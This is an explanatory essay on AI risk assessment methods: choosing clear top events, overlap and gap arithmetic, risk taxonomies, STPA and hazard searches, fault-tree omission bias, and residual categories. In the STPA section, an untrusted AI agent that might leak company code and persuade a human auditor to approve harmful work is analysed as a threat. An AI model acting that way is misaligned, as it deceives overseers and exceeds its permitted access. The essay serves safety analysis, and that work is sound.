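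It seems better to treat the crossing and its permanence as separate events. Suppose everyone accepts the expert's 30% chance that the share falls below half by the end of 2040. Someone persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues might think such a loss has a 90% chance of being permanent, while someone persuaded by Jedlička might say 10%. Their probabilities for a permanent loss are then 27% and 3%. Separating the events lets them see that their disagreement is entirely about recovery and look for evidence about that, whereas with a single combined event they would see only the ninefold difference.

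### Sceptics and concerned experts in 2023

A 2023 study gives some idea of how much forecasts depend on whether a question leaves room for slow outcomes. After experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about AI in its forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views and asked them to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the design. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts whom the effective altruism community, including staff of the study's funder, had recommended. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

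For eight weeks the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end they understood each other's arguments well but had hardly changed their views. The institute expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

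| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Over 60% of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

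The concerned group's final estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe was about 170 times the sceptics'. Its estimate for severe effects over a thousand years was only a third higher than theirs. The second question covered extinction, major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being, so it included outcomes that could build up slowly.

The question also allowed about 900 more years than the one about catastrophe by 2100, so it is hard to tell whether the wider range of harms or the later deadline narrowed the gap between the groups' forecasts. The later deadline probably accounts for much of the narrowing, because the groups still differed by a factor of 32 on a question that kept the 2100 deadline but required a less extreme outcome, the death of 60% of humanity. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all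 economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed much more about how soon AI would then displace humans as the main force in the world. A list of top events that ended in 2100 would make the sceptics look almost unconcerned, although many of them considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

The numbers deserve little weight. The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed, nobody can check a forecast for the next thousand years, and the answers, like those in the surveys of AI researchers, are now dated. The Forecasting Research Institute also doubted that its definition of "AI takeover" matched people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is a later journal article on the project.

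### Rights, and conditions to preserve

Defining a harm as the crossing of a threshold requires a measurable quantity, and some harms hardly have one. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Kasirzadeh cites research in which people changed their behaviour because they believed someone might be watching, whether or not anyone was. Suppose police install AI cameras that identify everyone at a demonstration, and fewer people come to the next one. Nobody can say exactly who stayed away because of the cameras, or how severely each of them was harmed.

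The analyst could invent a figure, perhaps $1,000 for every person who stays at home. The police could then justify the cameras by showing that they prevent enough theft. Many lawyers would object that this misunderstands rights, which are supposed to limit what a government may do for the sake of such gains. In *Responsibility and AI* (2019), a study for the Council of Europe, the legal scholar Karen Yeung raised the further problem that many systems together can weaken the social foundations that rights depend on, even if no individual has much of a claim against any one system.

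Instead of listing events to avoid, an analyst can list conditions that must continue to hold. Engineers who use STPA already do this when they turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "aircraft must keep the minimum separation". Ziosi and colleagues also mention a broader standard, ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and preserving a condition can be an objective. For AI in government, the conditions might include:

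- Anyone whom a public body detains or refuses a benefit can have a person reconsider the case within 30 days.
- The electoral authority can run a national election and count the votes with all its AI systems switched off.
- People can attend a lawful demonstration without the police identifying them.

Specifying a condition to preserve instead of an event to prevent makes little logical difference, because the condition's failure is itself an event, and an analyst can draw a fault tree for it. In practice, it changes who has to prove what. People who want protection from an event usually have to argue that it is likely and harmful enough to justify the cost. If a law requires a condition, a public body that wants to introduce an AI system has to show that the condition will still hold, and nobody has to assign a monetary value to a right. Officials can also test some conditions directly,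 for example by rehearsing an election count without AI.

Conditions have to pass the clarity test too, since "Democracy is preserved" is as vague as "AI causes a catastrophe". They can also conflict. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, it protects their incomes but gains power over them. They also warn that companies will try harder to get round a rule when it prevents more valuable uses of AI. A true-or-false condition doesn't show how close it is to failing, so officials would still need to track something like the share of reversible decisions from year to year.

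## Choosing a set of events that covers the risk

A long blackout, a deadly epidemic, a coup and a slow loss of citizens' influence have different causes and call for different safeguards, so an analyst who worries about all of them needs several top events. These events should overlap as little as possible and leave few gaps. They should also be similar in severity, or the smaller and more frequent ones will dominate the total.

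### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose an analyst lists two events for the coming year and gives them these made-up probabilities:

- A cyberattack that uses AI kills more than 1,000 people (0.02).
- AI agents that nobody is directing kill more than 1,000 people (0.03).

Both events happen if undirected agents launch a deadly cyberattack. If the probability of both is 0.01, the probability of at least one is 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.01, or 0.04. An analyst who added the two figures would report 0.05, which is a quarter too high.

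Overlap can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose a new shutdown system prevented every case in which both events happen. The true total would fall from 0.04 to 0.03, but the simple sum would fall from 0.05 to 0.03, so the system would seem to prevent twice as much risk as it does.

The analyst can remove the overlap by rewriting the list as three events: cyberattacks that people direct (0.01), cyberattacks by undirected agents (0.01), and other deadly acts by undirected agents (0.02). Assuming at most one such incident a year, these add up to 0.04. If nobody knows how much the two original events overlap, the total still can't be lower than the larger probability or higher than the sum, which gives a range of 0.03 to 0.05. For ten events at 0.01 each, the range is 0.01 to 0.10, which may be too wide to be useful.

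Gaps are harder to correct. If AI could also kill over 1,000 people in ways the analyst left out, with a combined probability of 0.02, the true total is 0.06, but the analyst can't detect the difference from their own figures.

### The lists that already exist

The EU's Code of Practice specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. One incident could fall under three of these headings, for example if an AI system that nobody can shut down manipulates laboratory staff into releasing a pathogen. A bloodless coup by officers with obedient AI systems might not fall under any of them. The Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks outside these four.

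The MIT AI Risk Repository is much longer. Peter Slattery and colleagues launched it in 2024 with 777 entries extracted from 43 earlier documents, and later updates took it past 1,600. Jackson and colleagues point out that many entries overlap, as one would expect when so many authors describe the same dangers. The repository is useful for checking whether a shorter list has missed something, but an analyst could not sensibly add up the probabilities of its entries. If each of 1,600 entries had a yearly probability of only 0.001, the sum would be 1.6, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

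Even a list this long may be incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues repeat Koessler and Schuett's warning that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness when there are no data to check it against. Koessler and Schuett still strongly recommend taxonomies to AI companies, because taxonomies organise the possible risks and can reveal more of them.

Many lists also mix causes, capabilities and outcomes, partly because people use the word "risk" for all three. The MIT repository, for example, has categories for malicious actors, dangerous capabilities and environmental harm. Koessler and Schuett use "risk" for both the final harm and its sources, because a source has sources of its own and analysts often need to assess those too. This is harmless in a discussion, but it leads to double counting when risks are added up. If commercial pressure leads a company to release a model with dangerous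 hacking skills, and a criminal then uses the model to black out a city, that one disaster could be counted under three entries.

The table below lists Chin's six catastrophic risks. The middle column classifies each risk by the hazard or result it mainly describes, and the last column gives its consequence in Chin's model.

| Entry | Kind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Capability | Mass injury and death |
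| Cyber offence | Capability | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains, more international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | Outcome | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | Outcome | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Outcome | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | Cause | International conflict and war |

Geopolitical risk is a cause because Chin's hazard is an unstable world, in which almost any event could start a war. An analyst who wanted a list of outcomes could start with the last column, but international conflict appears twice, and extinction is far more severe than most of the other consequences. Each outcome would also need a threshold and a time period to pass the clarity test.

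### Searching from the system and from the harm

An analyst can also build a list from scratch. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose searching for hazards systematically so that assessors don't keep returning to the familiar ones. They accept that nobody can list every way AI might cause harm, and sample hazards from as wide a range as possible. When time is limited, they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

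They index hazards under four kinds of "aspect":

- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows about risky subjects, such as biology or computer security.
- **Affordances:** the access and tools it has, such as an internet connection.
- **Impact domains:** where harm occurs, such as people's health or public infrastructure.

The index has five levels, from broadest to narrowest: these categories, groups, single aspects, clusters of hazards, and individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues intend the upper three levels to be comprehensive. The lower two contain only examples, and assessors must add hazards relevant to the system they are studying.

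Assessors then work through the index:

1. They choose an aspect and imagine it at its highest plausible level while the rest of the system stays the same. They ask what harm this would make possible.
2. They look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something harmful, and from incompetence, where it fails at something useful.
3. In more thorough assessments, they consider how aspects combine. Strong reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access might together allow an attack that no two of them would.
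4. They trace the steps from the aspect to a harm. For complicated cases they also start from the harm and work backwards, as in a fault tree.
5. They rate the severity and likelihood of each scenario in broad bands.

Assessors can find different hazards by working forward from a model's capabilities and backward from a harm. Suppose a town uses AI to schedule repairs at its pumping station. An assessor who starts from a model's hacking skill will find that a criminal could use it to shut down the pumps. Someone who starts from a hospital without water may also find that the scheduling system could keep postponing an urgent repair. An assessor who started from dangerous capabilities would probably miss that failure, because it requires neither an attacker nor a dangerous capability.

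The search grows quickly when assessors consider combinations of aspects. Thirty aspects form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a catalogue of known and imagined threats instead of a complete search.

The categories also overlap on purpose, because real risks rarely fit within strict boundaries. When team members disagree, the procedure favours the highest reasonable estimate. Both choices make the team less likely to overlook or underestimate a danger, but they would probably also make the sum of its estimates too high. There is little evidence yet of how well the method works. The published tool was an early version of a spreadsheet in its first user tests, so it isn't clear whether two teams would find similar hazards.

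### What Mylius found with STPA

STPA models a system as loops of control and feedback, and focuses on the people and programs that are supposed to keep the system safe. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to an AI company whose researchers use an AI agent to write code and run experiments. The agent can read valuable code and use the web, and the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. The example comes from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues, who proposed safeguards to stop such an agent from sending the code to outsiders.

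Mylius names six losses:

- loss of intellectual property
- lower research productivity
- damage to the company's reputation
- financial loss
- a breach of the law or of a contract
- loss of the company's ability to operate

All six are losses to the company, although he notes that a full analysis might include losses to others, such as harm to national security. He lists 18 hazards and traces one, the agent sending sensitive data outside, to the loss of intellectual property.

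He then maps who can give instructions to whom. For each instruction, such as an order to shut the agent down, he considers four ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it when it is needed, someone gives it when doing so causes harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, he looks for reasons each might happen.

The analysis revealed causes that the original sketch had not made explicit, several of which involve no broken component. Managers might delay a shutdown to finish an important project, and the security staff might lack the authority to overrule them. The agent might persuade a human auditor to approve harmful work. A technical safeguard might fail because of a software bug, with nobody checking whether it had worked.

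This is encouraging but limited evidence for STPA. Korbak and colleagues didn't intend their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. He also took his hazards from an existing account of the threats. His study therefore suggests that STPA can find overlooked causes of an event already chosen, but it doesn't test whether STPA would find an overlooked event.

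The losses on his list overlap heavily. He links the leak of sensitive data to four of the six, since the same leak could expose the company's secrets, damage its reputation, lead to a large fine and break the law. An analyst who added up the probabilities of those losses would count one leak four times. The overlap does no harm in STPA, because the method doesn't involve adding probabilities.

Such an analysis need not take a lot of work. In a pilot study at Google that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

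### Seven dimensions as a check for gaps

Once a list exists, an analyst can look for kinds of risk that are missing from it. Chin describes each risk on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? |
| Competency | Does the harm come from the AI succeeding or failing? |
| Entity | Do humans act, or AI systems, or both? |
| Polarity | Is there one agent, or do several interact? |
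| Linearity | Do the causes form a simple chain, or are there feedback loops? |
| Reach | Does the harm spread beyond those directly involved? |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a reaction to an earlier one? |

Chin gives CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control the same rating on five of the seven. In each, a single, competent AI causes direct harm through a simple chain of steps, and the harm stays with those involved. According to Chin, the capability tests that frontier AI developers typically run are also based on these three risks. A list of only these three would leave out harm from many interacting agents, even though about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. None of Chin's six risks is mainly about an AI system failing at its job, so the postponed pump repair would suggest adding a seventh.

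Some of the ratings are debatable. Chin treats the harm from a biological attack as confined to those directly involved, but a pandemic would kill people worldwide who had nothing to do with the attack. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that others may be useful. The dimensions are more useful for finding new events than for showing that a list is complete.

### The missing branches that people didn't notice

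Analysts need such prompts because people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. *Fault Trees*, a 1978 paper by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes a series of experiments on this problem. The researchers showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

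Other students saw a tree without three of the named branches. If they had noticed the omission, they would have moved those failures to "all other problems". The table compares what they put there with what they should have put there, judging by the answers of the students who saw the full tree.

| Branches removed | Failures that belonged under "all other problems" | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
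| None | 8 | 8 |
| Starting system, ignition system, vandalism | 47 | 14 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61 | 23 |

The students mostly distributed the missing failures among the branches they could still see. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions, so knowing the subject was not enough to prevent the error.

Hirt and Castellan offered a partly different explanation in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (1988). A person who sees no branch for the ignition system may reasonably decide that some ignition faults belong under the battery. On this account, some of the students remembered the failures but sorted them into vague categories. Clearly defined events would reduce this problem, but they wouldn't help anyone think of a cause that is missing altogether.

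Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it appeared as two separate branches. If a questionnaire on AI risks has separate entries for phishing, ransomware and sabotage but only one for biological attacks, experts may therefore give cyberattacks too large a share of the total.

### The residual category

A residual category is an explicit entry for everything the analyst has not listed. For the two events at the start, it might be "AI causes an incident that kills over 1,000 people and that neither of the other events covers". This entry passes the clarity test if there is a rule for when AI counts as the cause, but the analyst can't draw a fault tree beneath it without knowing its causes. Once someone identifies a cause, it can have its own entry.

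An analyst can estimate the residual by asking experts for the probability that AI kills over 1,000 people in any way, then subtracting the probability of the listed events. If the experts say 0.06 and the listed events come to 0.04, the residual is 0.02. But experts are unlikely to know the total probability so precisely. If they can say only that it is between 0.03 and 0.12, the residual could be anything from zero to 0.08.

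Another way to estimate the residual is to compare old lists with later incidents. If five of last year's 20 serious incidents were of kinds nobody had listed, the residual might be about a quarter of the total. But the sample would be doubtful. Ziosi and colleagues note that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may reflect public attention more than severity or probability. The sample would also omit events that have never happened.

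Even a rough estimate of the residual is better than leaving it out, because omitting it amounts to setting it at zero. Suppose the listed events have a probability of 0.04 and the residual is 0.02. A safeguard that halves only the listed risks lowers the total from 0.06 to 0.04. A general safeguard, such as spare hospital capacity, might halve every risk and lower the total to 0.03. An analyst who left out the residual would calculate a total of 0.02 with either safeguard and rate them as equally good.

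### What the workshop concluded

Jackson and colleagues report from a workshop with 22 experts that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk, because analysts can model only a small part of what might happen. There are no objective criteria for how many scenarios are enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where people have catalogued attacks for years, and it is harder to judge for loss of control, which has no comparable history.

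An incomplete list gives a lower bound only if its estimates are not too high and the analyst has removed the overlap between events. In the example with two events, suppose everything else adds only 0.005. The true total is then 0.045, so the simple sum of 0.05 would be too high even though the list is incomplete.

A sound lower bound can still settle some decisions. If the risk from the listed events alone exceeds the limit a regulator will accept, the regulator doesn't need to wait for a longer list. But a low figure from an incomplete list can't justify releasing an AI model, because the missing scenarios might push the total over the limit.

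Adding detail to each scenario doesn't fill the gaps between scenarios, and it can make the estimates less reliable while making them look more accurate. Participants doubted that the available data justified very complex risk models. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, while one with ten quantities has 45 pairs. Most analysts assume that the quantities are independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time when the steps are independent and 50% of the time when they always succeed or fail together.

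The participants leaned towards using several risk models, partly because the models inform different decisions. A regulator deciding whether a risk has crossed a limit needs a cautious estimate that is reliable close to that limit. A company choosing between safeguards needs a good account of the causes, and may not need an exact total. If one risk model put annual losses at $20 million and another at $200 million, but both showed the same one of three safeguards helping most, the company could choose that safeguard.

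Jackson and colleagues also suggest combining the results of different risk models, as weather forecasters do. Agreement between models gives more confidence in the results, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter. This works less well if the models share a source of error, such as relying on the same few experts or leaving out the same scenario, because they could agree closely and still be wrong.

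### Many narrow models or one total

Wisakanto and colleagues argue against reducing an assessment to a single number, which hides how risks differ and how they affect each other. They group scenarios under headings that suit different readers, such as failures of critical infrastructure or breakdowns of government. Narrow risk models also let specialists work on what they know. For example, an expert on power grids can improve the blackout estimate without having to assess pandemics.

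But some decisions depend on the total risk. Suppose a company accepts any risk with a yearly probability below 0.01, and eight teams each report a probability of 0.005 for a different disaster. Each risk is acceptable under the company's rule, but the probability that at least one of the disasters happens in a year could be as high as 0.04. A government that wants to limit the overall danger from AI would need to know this combined probability, which no single team's report would give.

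The two approaches are compatible if the teams plan from the start to calculate a total. They need to use the same period and severity threshold, and agree which team counts an incident that fits two descriptions. Someone also has to take responsibility for the residual category, since no specialist covers it. The total will usually be a range. With the figures above, the listed events come to 0.04 and the residual is between zero and 0.08, so the total is between 0.04 and 0.12. If the government's limit is 0.03, the listed events alone exceed it. Whether the total exceeds a limit of 0.05 depends on the residual, so the government has to decide whether a developer may go ahead while the size of the residual is unknown.
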